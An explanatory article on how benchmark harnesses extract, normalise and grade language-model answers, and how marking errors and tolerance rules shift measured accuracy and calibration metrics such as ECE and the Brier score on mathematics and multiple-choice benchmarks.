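# How answer extraction and tolerance rules change the measured calibration of language models

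## How a benchmark turns a response into a calibration score

A language model is a program that generates text, and a benchmark is a fixed set of questions that researchers use to measure what a model can do. Most benchmarks report accuracy, the share of questions the model answers correctly. Some also report calibration, or how closely a model's confidence in its answers matches how often those answers are right. For example, suppose a weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on each of 100 days. If it rains on about 70 of them, the forecasts are well calibrated. If it rains on only 50, the forecaster was overconfident, and if it rains on 90, underconfident.

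Calibration is separate from accuracy. A model that answers 30% of hard questions correctly is well calibrated if it gives each answer 30% confidence, while a model that answers 90% correctly is overconfident if it gives every answer 100%. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define calibration formally: among all answers with confidence p, the share that agrees with the correct answer should equal p. They add in a footnote that a free-form answer agrees if it captures the meaning of the reference answer, whatever its wording.

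An evaluation harness is the software that prompts a model, finds its answer, marks it and computes the scores. The harness contains a grader, which decides whether the answer is correct and may be a program, a person or a second language model (a "judge"). Graders make mistakes, and each mistake changes the measured accuracy but not the model's confidence, so it also changes the measured calibration.

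### Measures of calibration

The simplest measure is the confidence gap:

confidence gap = average confidence − measured accuracy

A positive gap means overconfidence and a negative gap means underconfidence. Because the gap is an average, opposite errors cancel. A model that is 20 points overconfident on half the questions and 20 points underconfident on the other half has a gap of zero.

To catch such cases, researchers sort the answers into groups, or bins, of similar confidence and compare confidence with accuracy inside each one. Expected calibration error (ECE) averages the absolute differences:

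ECE = Σ (n_b ÷ N) × |c_b − a_b|

Here N is the number of answers, n_b the number in bin b, c_b their average confidence and a_b their accuracy. Root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error squares the differences first, so that large ones weigh more:

RMS calibration error = √( Σ (n_b ÷ N) × (c_b − a_b)² )

The absolute version never exceeds the squared one, as *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) points out. Both depend on the choice of bins. Mei and colleagues divide the confidence scale into equal-width bins, while *AugMix* (2019), a paper on image classifiers, puts 100 predictions in each bin.

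The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between each confidence p_i and the mark y_i, which is 1 for right and 0 for wrong:

Brier score = (1 ÷ N) × Σ (p_i − y_i)²

An answer with 80% confidence adds 0.04 to the sum if the grader marks it right and 0.64 if the grader marks it wrong. *AugMix* notes that the score equals the square of the RMS calibration error plus a "refinement" term, which is large when right and wrong answers share the same confidence level.

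Neither kind of calibration error shows whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), models trained on clean labels had an average confidence 6.6 points above their accuracy and an ECE of 7.0%. With 10% of the training labels corrupted, average confidence was 4.6 points below accuracy and the ECE was 6.4%. The comparison includes only one run with corrupted labels, and the errors were in the training data rather than the marking, but the same arithmetic applies elsewhere, so a model can switch from overconfidence to underconfidence with little change in its ECE. Sakai (2024), in *Evaluating System Responses Based On Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, constructs an example with nine answers in three bins, where raising the confidence of one wrong answer from 0.4 to 0.6 lowers the ECE from 0.178 to 0.156. The bin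 that holds this answer was underconfident on average, so raising the answer's confidence brings the bin's average confidence closer to its accuracy, even though the answer is wrong.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means that confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones no better than chance. AUROC measures only ranking and ignores the level of confidence, so a model that attaches 99% to every right answer and 98% to every wrong one scores 1 no matter how overconfident it is.

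### Where the confidence comes from

All of these formulas need a confidence value, which researchers obtain in several ways. Stated confidence is a probability that the model writes out with its answer, such as "80% sure". Token probability is computed by the model as it generates text. A language model builds text from small units called tokens and computes a probability for each possible next one, so on a multiple-choice question a harness can read the probability of the letter "B". Some methods combine the two. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes an early approach that had a model check an answer and used the probability of the token "True" as the confidence value.

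These signals can disagree widely. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, compared them on the same questions for five small open models. On MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with ten options per question, average stated confidence was 25 to 60 points above average token probability and 60 to 78 points above accuracy. They scored accuracy from the first character of the response, so any right answer that this rule missed would inflate the gap between stated confidence and accuracy without changing the gap between the two confidence signals.

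Measured calibration also depends on how the harness computes confidence from token probabilities. It can use the raw probability of the chosen letter, or normalize it by dividing by the total probability of all the valid letters. Karmakar and Chatterjee computed ECE both ways for 125 combinations of model, dataset and prompt, and the two results differed by 0.149 on average. In the most extreme combination, the ECE was 0.891 with raw probabilities and 0.066 with normalized ones.

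A benchmark can also ask the same question many times and treat the frequency of an answer as the model's confidence in it. If 48 of 64 responses agree, the confidence is 75%. The marking rules then affect measured confidence as well as accuracy, because the harness must decide which responses agree before it can count them. If "25 million" and "25,000,000" count as different answers, the most common answer gets a smaller share of the responses, and the model looks less confident than it would under a looser rule.

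### One response, step by step

Suppose a benchmark includes a question about a country's population, the reference answer is 24.8 million, and the model's response is "roughly 25 million, 80% sure". Turning this response into a score takes five steps, and the harness can change the result at each one.

The benchmark first extracts an answer from the response. *Filters*, part of the documentation for the commonly used lm-evaluation-harness, gives an example rule that searches for the words "The answer is" followed directly by digits, commas or points. The rule finds no match in this response. If the model had written "The answer is 25 million", the rule would have captured "25" and lost the "million". A rule that takes the last number in the text would extract 80, which is the confidence. Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* that in real outputs, too,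 one response can yield different answers or no answer, depending on the extraction rule.

Normalisation then removes differences of form that should not matter. Inspect, the harness of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has a numeric mode that strips currency signs, thousands separators and formatting marks before it compares numbers. According to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.scorer*, the mode keeps percent signs because "60%" could mean 60 or 0.6. An answer of "60%" therefore does not match a reference of 60 unless the benchmark's designer lists both forms. The steps described in *inspect_ai.scorer* do not include expanding "25 million" into 25,000,000.

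The comparison rule determines whether what remains agrees with the reference. UK AISI's *Standard Scorers* lists rules including a search for the reference anywhere in the response, a match at the end of the response, an exact match of the whole response, a test of mathematical equivalence and a judge. If the reference is 24.8 million, an exact match rejects an answer of 25 million. The two numbers differ by about 0.8%, so a tolerance of 0.5% also rejects the answer, but a tolerance of 1% accepts it. A judge might accept or reject it. Searching the whole response can also mark a wrong answer right, because if the reference were 80, the rule would find it in "80% sure".

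A benchmark also needs a rule for missing values. Under UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*, a response counts as wrong and stays in the total if the extraction rule can't find an answer in it. If the judge's verdict is unreadable, the answer drops out of the total, on the grounds that the measuring instrument failed, not the model. The document gives an example with one right answer, one wrong answer, one scoring error and one unreadable verdict. Inspect leaves out the last two and reports 50% accuracy, while a harness that counted all four would report 25%. If the average confidence were 70%, it would exceed accuracy by 20 points with Inspect's method and by 45 with the other.

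Responses can also lack a usable confidence value. With one prompt wording, only 0.2% of Mistral-7B's responses on a sentiment benchmark contained a confidence that Karmakar and Chatterjee's software could read. They left a combination of model, prompt and benchmark out of their averages for stated confidence if fewer than 80% of its responses had a readable value. The code in *AssertBench* (2025), a benchmark of whether models stand by their judgments, discards individual answers without a confidence value. Inspect has a general setting for missing values that lets a benchmark's designer stop with an error, skip the answer or enter a zero. Entering zeros can make an overconfident model look better calibrated. If a model is 60% accurate and 90 of its 100 answers have an average confidence of 70%, entering zeros for the other ten lowers the average to 63% and shrinks the gap between confidence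 and accuracy from 10 points to 3.

Aggregation combines the marks and confidences using the formulas above. An answer of "roughly 25 million, 80% sure" is 20 points underconfident if the grader marks it right and 80 points overconfident if the grader marks it wrong. In a benchmark of 100 questions, that one decision changes the confidence gap by one point. If a harness saves its responses, researchers can see how a rule affects the score by re-scoring the same text under a different rule. In lm-evaluation-harness, a benchmark's designer can also attach several extraction rules to one set of outputs and get a separate score for each.

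### From marking errors to the confidence gap

A grader can mark a right answer wrong (a false rejection) or a wrong answer right (a false acceptance). The false rejection rate is the share of right answers that the grader marks wrong, and the false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that it marks right.

The effect on accuracy follows from counting. Right answers make up a share of all answers equal to the true accuracy, and the grader keeps the fraction of them that it does not reject. Wrong answers make up the rest, and the grader lets a fraction of them through. Adding the two groups gives:

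measured accuracy = true accuracy × (1 − false rejection rate) + (1 − true accuracy) × false acceptance rate

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the same relationship for judges, and run it in reverse to estimate true accuracy from measured accuracy. Subtracting both sides from average confidence turns it into a statement about calibration:

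measured gap = true gap + true accuracy × false rejection rate − (1 − true accuracy) × false acceptance rate

False rejections therefore make a model look more overconfident than it is, and false acceptances hide overconfidence.

Suppose a model has an average confidence of 70% and a true accuracy of 60%, a gap of 10 points. If the grader rejects 20% of right answers and accepts no wrong ones, it rejects 12 of the 60 right answers in every 100. Measured accuracy falls to 48% and the gap grows to 22 points, more than twice its true size. If the grader instead rejects no right answers but accepts 25% of wrong ones, it accepts 10 of the 40 wrong answers. Measured accuracy rises to 70% and the gap falls to zero. If the grader has both faults, measured accuracy is 58% and the gap is 12 points, which is close to the true gap even though the grader has mismarked 22 of every 100 answers.

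The balance between the two errors depends on the model's true accuracy, because only right answers can be falsely rejected and only wrong answers can be falsely accepted. The table applies the same two error rates at three levels of true accuracy and shows how many points each moves the confidence gap.

| True accuracy | 20% false rejection only | 25% false acceptance only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
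| 30% | +6 | −17.5 | −11.5 |
| 60% | +12 | −10 | +2 |
| 90% | +18 | −2.5 | +15.5 |

If a grader makes both kinds of error, they cancel at a break-even accuracy equal to the false acceptance rate divided by the sum of the false acceptance and false rejection rates. In the table, this is about 56%. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones overstates accuracy for models below 75% and understates it for models above. So if a benchmark keeps the same grader as models improve, and its error rates stay constant, the grading will make later models look more overconfident than earlier ones even when their true gaps are equal.

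Automatic grading can have a high error rate in practice. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) compared exact match with human judgments of 141 answers to open-ended questions. People judged 115 of the answers right. Exact match rejected 48 of those, or 42%, and accepted none of the 26 wrong answers. Accuracy was therefore 82% by human judgment and 48% by exact match. Exact match would add 34 points to the gap (average confidence minus accuracy), whatever the average confidence on these answers. A looser rule, which accepts any answer that contains the reference, rejected 19 right answers and accepted 2 wrong ones, and would add 12 points. Both gap figures are calculated here from the paper's counts. The paper itself measures the effect of the labels on Brier scores.

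### When errors cluster at one confidence level

The formula for the gap needs only average error rates, so it holds however the grader's errors are distributed across confidence levels. Calibration error does depend on that distribution, and in practice grader errors can correlate with confidence. In the next example, average confidence is again 70% and true accuracy 60%, but 50 answers have 90% confidence and 50 have 50%. In each group 30 answers are right, so the model is 30 points overconfident in the upper group and 10 points underconfident in the lower one. The errors in the table below are the 12 false rejections and 10 false acceptances from the earlier example, concentrated in one group or the other.

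| Marking errors | Measured accuracy | Confidence gap | ECE | RMS calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | +10 | 20 | 22.4 |
| 12 false rejections at 50% confidence | 48% | +22 | 22 | 23.4 |
| 12 false rejections at 90% confidence | 48% | +22 | 32 | 38.8 |
| 10 false acceptances at 50% confidence | 70% | 0 | 30 | 30.0 |
| 10 false acceptances at 90% confidence | 70% | 0 | 10 | 10.0 |

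False acceptances at the lower level remove the gap but raise the ECE from 20 to 30, because they make an underconfident group look even more underconfident. Grading errors can also make the model look worse by the gap and better by the ECE. If the grader rejects five right answers at 50% confidence, measured accuracy in that group falls from 60% to 50%, which matches its stated confidence. The gap then grows from 10 points to 15, while the ECE falls from 20 to 15.

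### What "80% sure" refers to

The calculations so far have assumed an agreed definition of a correct answer, but prompts that ask for confidence seldom give one. The basic prompt of Mei and colleagues asks for an answer "and the confidence in your answer between 0 and 100". *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) tests requests for the "probability", the "confidence" or the "certainty" that the answer is correct. None of these wordings specifies how close a numerical answer must be to count as correct.

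The 80% in "roughly 25 million, 80% sure" could therefore be the probability that the figure is exactly right, that it is close enough for the purpose, or that a grader will mark it right under a rule the model has never seen. These events have different probabilities. The chance that a population is exactly 25,000,000 is practically zero, and the word "roughly" suggests that the answer isn't meant to be exact. The chance that the example rule from lm-evaluation-harness would mark the response right is zero, because the response lacks the words "The answer is".

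Whether a numerical estimate counts as correct depends on the tolerance. Suppose a model answers 25 million, and the available evidence supports a bell curve centred on that figure with a standard deviation of 1 million. The probability that the true figure lies within 1% of the answer is about 20%, rising to 79% for within 5% and 99% for within 10%. A stated confidence of 80% is therefore about right if the tolerance is 5%. If a benchmark applies a 1% tolerance to many such answers, it will mark about 20% of them correct and report a gap of about 60 points between confidence and accuracy, even though the model's estimates were as good as the evidence allowed and the grader applied its rule correctly.

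It is reasonable to test whether a capable model anticipates strict marking and lowers its confidence accordingly, but this measures how well the model guesses the rule. The result is of little use to someone deciding whether to rely on "roughly 25 million". The choice of standard also determines what counts as a marking error. A rule that rejects 25 million when the reference answer is 24.8 million is correct for someone who needs the population to the nearest hundred thousand, but it commits a false rejection for someone who needs only a rough figure, and the value of "true accuracy" in the formula changes as a result.

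## Mathematics benchmarks: the same responses marked by different rules

Accuracy scores for the same saved mathematics responses can differ by as much as 78 points depending on the marking rule, even though most mathematics problems have a single correct answer and should be easy to mark. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) chose mathematics for this reason for their calibration study, *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*.

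Most of the evidence comes from two benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps to solve and have a number as the answer. MATH contains competition problems whose answers can also be fractions, roots, intervals or matrices, which models write in LaTeX, a typesetting language. Many researchers use only part of MATH, such as the 500-problem sample MATH-500 or the hardest problems, labeled "Level 5".

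### How a rule finds the answer

A model usually writes out its working, so a response can contain a dozen numbers besides the answer. GSM8K's reference solutions put the final number after four hash marks, and a strict extraction rule requires the model to do the same. A more flexible rule takes the last number in the text. The training toolkit XTuner offers both, and searches only the last 300 characters of a response. MATH's reference solutions put the answer inside \boxed{}, a LaTeX command that draws a box around it, and many harnesses look for it there. The EvalScope harness also uses \boxed{} for GSM8K. Other harnesses require a fixed closing sentence, such as "The final answer is 18. I hope it is correct."

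Suppose a model responds: "4 × 6 = 24 rolls, and 24 − 6 = 18 remain. #### 18 (90% sure)". The rules extract different answers from it:

| Extraction rule | Extracted answer |
|---|---|
| Number after "####" | 18 |
| Last number | 90 |
| First number after an equals sign | 24 |
| Boxed expression | None |
| Fixed closing sentence | None |

A harness can also apply several rules in order. On MATH, *Confidence-Calibrated Inference Expansion for Evaluator-Guided Test-Time Reasoning* (2026) looks for a "Final Answer" label first, then the last displayed expression, then the last number or algebraic expression. The later rules recover answers that the first one misses, but they can also pick up an expression that the model did not give as its answer. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) takes the number after "answer is", "equals" or "=" as the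 GSM8K answer, with further patterns as a fallback. Hakim checked 200 random responses by hand and found 98.5% of the extractions correct.

### When the rule finds nothing

Both studies mark a response wrong if every pattern fails, though the model may have answered in another format or reached its length limit before answering. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, gave the GSM8K test set of 1,319 problems to Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and varied the maximum length of its responses. With a limit of 256 tokens, 59.2% of the responses reached the limit and accuracy was 51.55%. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, only 0.2% reached it and accuracy was 93.18%. In a separate run, Verma switched on the model's thinking mode, in which it reasons at length before it answers. The model used all 256 tokens on reasoning, never reached an answer and scored 8.4%.

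The effect of such cut-off responses on calibration depends on where the confidence comes from. If the model states its confidence after the answer, a cut-off response contains no answer and no confidence, and a harness that drops responses without a confidence value will exclude it from the confidence gap. If the model states its confidence first, or the harness computes it from token probabilities, the response has a confidence value and counts as a wrong answer, which makes the model look more overconfident.

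When a benchmark uses the frequency of an answer as the model's confidence, missing answers can change both the prediction and its confidence. *Bernoulli On-Policy Distillation* (2026) samples eight responses to each MATH-500 problem, groups equivalent answers and treats the largest group as the model's prediction. All responses without an extractable answer go into one group labelled "INVALID". Suppose a model solves a problem correctly all eight times, but the rule extracts only three of the answers. INVALID is then the largest group, with five responses, and the harness records 62.5% confidence in an answer that can't match the reference. If the rule extracts five of the answers, the harness records 62.5% confidence in the right answer. The model's actual consistency is 100% in both cases, but it looks overconfident in the first and underconfident in the second.

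### One set of GSM8K responses, three scores

Verma generated one set of Qwen3-8B responses to the 1,319 GSM8K problems, with a limit of 512 tokens, and marked the same responses under three rules to measure the effect of extraction alone.

| Extraction rule | Answers marked right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| "Answer is", "final answer" or a closing equals sign, otherwise the last number | 720 | 54.59% |
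| Number after "####" | 1,159 | 87.87% |
| Last number in the response | 1,192 | 90.37% |

The loosest rule gave the lowest score. Its patterns often matched an intermediate step, so it extracted the wrong number from responses that ended with the right one. If all 1,192 answers that the last-number rule accepted are correct, the loose rule rejected at least 39% of them. The strict rule did much better, but it missed some responses in which the final value came later than the marker.

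Verma warns against concluding that the last number is always the best choice. Hakim's patterns resemble the loose rule but passed a manual check, so the same kind of rule can work on one set of responses and fail on another.

Permissive extraction can also credit responses that should be marked wrong. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) tested whether models recognise 347 true theorems as true. A permissive rule substantially inflated the scores of untrained models, so the researchers gave credit only when a model committed to an answer. They call the ability to recognise true theorems "calibration", but they did not measure stated confidence.

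### Comparing strings and comparing values

The simplest comparison rule, an exact match of the two strings after normalisation, works well for GSM8K, where nearly every answer is a plain number, and much less well for MATH. Zhengze Zhou's *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026) gives five examples of correct MATH-500 answers that a string comparison rejected:

| Reference answer | Model's answer |
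|---|---|
| 1/2 | (1/2), in parentheses |
| 1/2 | 0.5 |
| √8 | 2√2 |
| (x − 1)² | x² − 2x + 1 |
| (p − q)/2 | ½(p − q) |

The alternative is to test for algebraic equivalence. Software converts both expressions into mathematical objects and checks whether they have the same value. Math-Verify, an open-source grader, does this with the algebra library SymPy. SymPy alone isn't enough. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) lists failures of an older grader that also used it. That grader couldn't read intervals, matrices or "100%", reduced the equation 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 to the number 0, and treated "k = 1" as different from "1". It also rejected 0.333333 for 1/3, which Math-Verify accepts as a rounded value.

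An equivalence test can also be too lenient. If a problem asks the model to simplify √8, the right answer is 2√2, but a rule that checks only the value would accept √8 unchanged.

Rule-based graders mostly err by rejecting right answers. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three popular graders, including Math-Verify, on responses to problems from four mathematics datasets. GPT-4o supplied the reference labels, which agreed closely with human judgments on 1,000 examples. More than 99% of the answers a grader accepted were right, but the graders rejected 14% of right answers on average and up to 22% on the hardest dataset. For a model with 90% true accuracy, a 14% false rejection rate would add 12.6 points to the confidence gap.

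Huang and colleagues also found that false rejections become more common as models get stronger, because stronger models solve complex problems whose correct answers the rules mark wrong. This is another reason an unchanged grader tends to make later models look more overconfident than earlier ones.

Many researchers now have a language model re-check the answers that the rules reject. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) uses GPT-5.2 in this way for GSM8K and MATH-500. The second check can make a large difference on difficult problems. In *StudyBench* (2026), which tests olympiad-level problem-solving, the rules accepted 739 of 6,720 answers from Qwen3-8B, and a judge accepted another 1,753. Measured accuracy rose from 11% to 37%, which would lower the confidence gap by 26 points. These figures assume the judge was correct, and if it accepted wrong answers, they overstate how many correct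 answers the rules rejected. Because the judge checks only rejected answers, it can raise measured accuracy but can't correct a false acceptance by the rules.

Math-Verify does not always give the higher score. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) compared it with a standard rule-based grader on MATH-500, counting a problem as solved if any of 20 responses was marked correct. Math-Verify gave lower scores to six of the eight models. The instruction-tuned DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, scored 95.2% with the standard grader and 89.4% with Math-Verify. The scores alone don't show whether the standard grader accepted wrong answers or Math-Verify rejected right ones. For Kimi-K2, the choice of grader determined whether the instruction-tuned version beat the base model.

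### MATH-500: from 18.55% to 96.35%

Extraction and comparison can fail on the same responses. Zhou separated the two effects using eight responses from Qwen3-8B to each MATH-500 problem, 4,000 in all. The prompt asked the model to end with a line of the form "Answer: X". But Qwen3's training had taught it to put final answers in a box, and it often did only that. Zhou marked the responses with three scorers:

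| Scorer | Extraction rule | Comparison rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "Answer:" line | Identical strings | 18.55% |
| B | "Answer:" line, otherwise a boxed expression | Identical strings | 78.15% |
| C | Math-Verify's own rules | Algebraic equivalence | 96.35% |

The step from A to B changes only the extraction rule and adds 59.6 points. The step from B to C adds another 18.2 points, which Zhou attributes to algebraic equivalence, but it also changes the extraction rule because Math-Verify has its own. Results from AIME, a competition whose answers are all whole numbers, suggest that the attribution is mostly right. Whole numbers have few equivalent forms, and the step from B to C adds only 2.5 points on the 2024 AIME problems and 1.25 on the 2025 ones.

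The split also depends on the order of the steps. If Zhou had introduced algebraic equivalence first, it could have helped only the responses with an "Answer:" line, and more of the total would have been attributed to extraction.

Small open models now do so well on MATH that marking errors can outnumber real mistakes. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) describes the benchmark as saturated for Qwen3 even at 8 billion parameters. Scorer B marked 21.85% of Zhou's responses as wrong. If scorer C is correct, about five in six of those responses were right.

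An unfamiliar answer format can lower a model's score even when the marking is correct. An earlier experiment, reported in *Answer Format Sensitivity in Qwen3 Math Reasoning Evaluation* (Sang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), compared two prompts on four sizes of Qwen3 with the thinking mode off. One prompt asked for an "Answer:" line and the other for a boxed answer. On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B scored 60.4% with the first prompt and 80.5% with the second. Across three benchmarks, the "Answer:" rule missed a correct boxed answer in 9.5% of that model's responses, compared with 18.1% for the smallest model and 2.7% for the largest. Even with credit for these answers, every model scored well below its accuracy with the boxed prompt, so the instruction itself seems to have made the models worse at the problems.

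Extraction lowered Qwen3-8B's score by far less here than the 59.6 points in Zhou's experiment. Sang and colleagues had turned off the thinking mode, and their prompt repeated the format instruction. Either difference may have led the model to follow the instruction more often.

### When training changes the format

Zhou noticed the scoring problem while working on CRISP, a training method that teaches a model to reason more briefly. After 100 training steps, Qwen3-8B's average response on MATH-500 had fallen from about 4,900 tokens to 2,050. The model also formatted its answers more plainly, writing "1/2" instead of elaborate LaTeX and often giving an "Answer:" line without a box.

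| Scorer | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18.55% | 84.97% | +66.42 |
| B | 78.15% | 85.70% | +7.55 |
| C | 96.35% | 93.00% | −3.35 |

Scorer A shows a very large improvement and scorer C a small decline. Most of the improvement under A came from the new format, which A could parse, unlike the old one. The new format also caused extraction failures under C. Without a box, Math-Verify's default rule recognises an answer after "Answer:" only if it is a number or a simple arithmetic expression, so it missed answers such as "Evelyn" or "north", as well as multiple-choice letters and some fractions and sets.

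Zhou addressed this by adding a fourth scorer, D. It runs Math-Verify as before, then puts the content of the "Answer:" line in a box and runs Math-Verify again, accepting the response if either attempt succeeds. This recovered 129 of the trained model's 4,000 responses and raised its accuracy to about 96.2%. Before training, D had added at most 0.73 points for any model, so the best scorer for the original model was not the best for the trained model.

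The choice of scorer also changes whether training appears to improve accuracy. Under scorer C, the larger Qwen3-14B falls from 94.5% before training to 91.0% after. When the answers that D recovers are added, accuracy is at most 95.3% before training and 96.5% after, a small improvement. But D also has a weakness, because it gives a response with two conflicting answers two chances to match the reference.

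### The Open LLM Leaderboard disputes

These problems first drew wide attention through the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of open models. In 2023 the leaderboard added DROP, a benchmark in which models read a passage and then count, sort or calculate. Most models scored below 10 out of 100, including some that did well on everything else.

Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard: DROP deep dive* attributes the low scores to two faults. First, when the software normalised answers, it converted the reference answer "10" to "10.0" but left a "10" in the response unchanged if a line break followed it, so the two never matched. Second, the software ended each response at the first full stop. This cut 12.25 to "12", and none of the five models that the investigators examined closely got a decimal answer right. Models that wrote no full stop after their answer carried on into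 a new passage and lost marks for the extra words.

When the investigators re-scored the saved DROP responses after cutting them at the first line break, the scores became consistent with those on the other benchmarks, but they could not recover the missing decimals. Correct results would have required new responses to more than half of the examples, and Hugging Face removed DROP from the leaderboard instead. GSM8K had a similar fault because the harness ended responses at a colon and marked them wrong if the answer would have come after it. The maintainers kept that rule for the time being because they wanted reproducible results and lacked the computing power to re-run more than 6,000 models.

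A later version of the leaderboard used MATH Level 5. Its prompt included five worked examples, each ending with the fixed closing sentence, and the grader read an answer only from that sentence. In July 2024, the user invalid-access (2024) pointed out in *What's up with the MATH Lvl 5 score* that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, one of the best open models of the time, had scored 2.72%. That September, the user SandInTheDunes noted in *Possibility that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct evaluation was not recorded correctly* that the instruction-trained version of Qwen2.5 had scored far below the original model.

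The maintainers replied that the low scores were deliberate. They said both models often gave correct answers but ignored the format in the examples, which a good model should be able to follow. SandInTheDunes objected that real users care about the answer. The maintainers countered that users also give examples when they want data in a particular format, and that a model that can't follow those examples may be useless for such tasks. In an October reply to ChuckMcSneed in *Re-evaluate Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct*, they acknowledged the limits of their approach and said they might loosen the format to focus on mathematical ability.

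Their defence makes sense for a benchmark meant to test both skills. A comment in the code of Oumi, a training toolkit, likewise says that the strict "####" rule "also tests the formatting of the model". Combining the skills is a problem for measuring calibration, though, because a model that is 90% sure of its answer is not predicting whether its closing sentence will have the required format. If the grader rejects the answer for its format, the confidence gap counts a formatting failure as overconfidence. A benchmark can avoid this by reporting format-following as a separate score.

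In February 2025 Hugging Face announced that it had re-evaluated all 3,751 models on the leaderboard with Math-Verify. The average model was marked correct on 61 more of the 1,324 problems, a gain of 4.66 points. The gains were largest in algebra, where answers are often sets or matrices. A few models gained nearly 90 points there. Scores for Qwen models more than doubled, and those for DeepSeek models, which usually box their answers, almost tripled. Nvidia's AceMath models moved to the top of the mathematics ranking. The first four places in the overall ranking did not change, but many other models rose by 200 places or more.

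### What the swings would do to measured confidence

None of these re-scoring experiments recorded the models' confidence, so the table below shows what their results would mean for a model that states 90% confidence in every answer. Scorer D's accuracy is scorer C's accuracy plus the share of answers that D recovered.

| Responses | Marking rule | Measured accuracy | Confidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|
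| GSM8K | Loose patterns | 54.59% | +35.41 |
| GSM8K | Number after "####" | 87.87% | +2.13 |
| GSM8K | Last number | 90.37% | −0.37 |
| MATH-500, before training | Scorer A | 18.55% | +71.45 |
| MATH-500, before training | Scorer B | 78.15% | +11.85 |
| MATH-500, before training | Scorer C | 96.35% | −6.35 |
| MATH-500, after training | Scorer A | 84.97% | +5.03 |
| MATH-500, after training | Scorer B | 85.70% | +4.30 |
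| MATH-500, after training | Scorer C | 93.00% | −3.00 |
| MATH-500, after training | Scorer D | 96.23% | −6.23 |

On GSM8K, the same model is badly overconfident or almost perfectly calibrated, depending on the scorer. On MATH-500 before training, it measures as 12 points overconfident under scorer B and 6 points underconfident under scorer C, so a developer would lower its confidence if using B and raise it if using C. Under scorer A, training appears to remove 66 points of overconfidence, although the model's stated confidence does not change.

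The gaps would be the same for any confidence values that average 90%, but the ECE would also depend on which answers the grader mismarks. For instance, if complicated expressions appear mainly in hard problems, false rejections might cluster among lower-confidence answers.

No published experiment seems to have re-scored mathematics responses and measured their calibration under each rule. Feng and colleagues come closest by comparing graders with human labels, but they used open-ended questions. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports a smaller check, also on question answering, in which a manual review of 214 answers that did not match the reference exactly changed two of the judge's decisions. The ECE stayed the same for all three confidence measures. The two errors were a false rejection and a borderline false acceptance, so correcting both left accuracy unchanged. A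 judge that makes so few errors has little effect on calibration, but the string comparisons above made hundreds of errors.

Marking errors can also affect a model's confidence values if developers use the marks to correct those values. Ma and colleagues tested isotonic regression, a method that learns from marked examples how to convert a model's raw confidence into a better estimate, and found that as few as 50 examples were often enough. The method treats a right answer that the grader rejected as a wrong answer. If a developer applied it to Zhou's original responses with scorer B's marks, a constant confidence of 90% would become about 78%. The calibration gap would then be close to zero by scorer B's marks, but by scorer C's marks the corrected model would be 18 points underconfident, up from 6 before the correction.

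## Multiple-choice benchmarks: reading the chosen letter

Multiple-choice questions avoid most of the problems of comparing mathematical answers, because a letter either matches the reference or doesn't. The harness still has to identify which letter the model chose. It can compare the probabilities that the model computes for the letters, search the response for a pattern such as "the answer is C", or use a second model to extract the letter. Each method can go wrong when the model reasons before it chooses.

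### Comparing the probabilities of the letters

MMLU is a benchmark of four-option questions in 57 subjects. In its original scoring method, the prompt ends with "Answer:", and the harness compares the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next token. The most probable letter counts as the model's choice, so the model doesn't need to generate any text.

Models trained to follow instructions often begin with words such as "Sure" or "Let's look at each option" instead of the letter. The first-token probabilities are then a poor guide to the letter that comes later. *Look at the Text* (2024) compared these probabilities with the written answers on MMLU. Gemma-7B scored 30.2% by first-token probability and 50.8% by its written answers, while Mistral-7B scored about 53% both ways. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that the first-token method was more sensitive to the prompt's format and more biased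 towards particular options than reading the written answer.

A harness can instead let the model reason first, then read the probability of its final letter. This finds the right letter but distorts the confidence. In *Multiple Choice Questions*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on MMLU with two prompts, one asking for the letter alone and the other for at least three steps of reasoning first. Reasoning raised the ECE of five models. Llama-3.1-8B's rose from 0.11 to 0.28, while GPT-4o's fell slightly, from 0.13 to 0.11.

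Reasoning also changed some of the answers, so the researchers repeated the comparison on questions where a model chose the same option both times. The marks on these questions were identical, so only the confidence could differ. ECE rose for all seven models, from 0.06 to 0.21 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.07 to 0.09 for GPT-4o.

This is probably because once a model has written "so the answer must be C", C is the obvious next letter whether or not the reasoning is sound. In one of Fu and colleagues' examples, a model had to pick the option that is not a symptom of anaphylaxis. In its reasoning, it wrongly listed bradycardia, a slow heartbeat, as a symptom, then correctly picked it as the exception. Its confidence was about 10 points higher than when it gave the same answer without reasoning.

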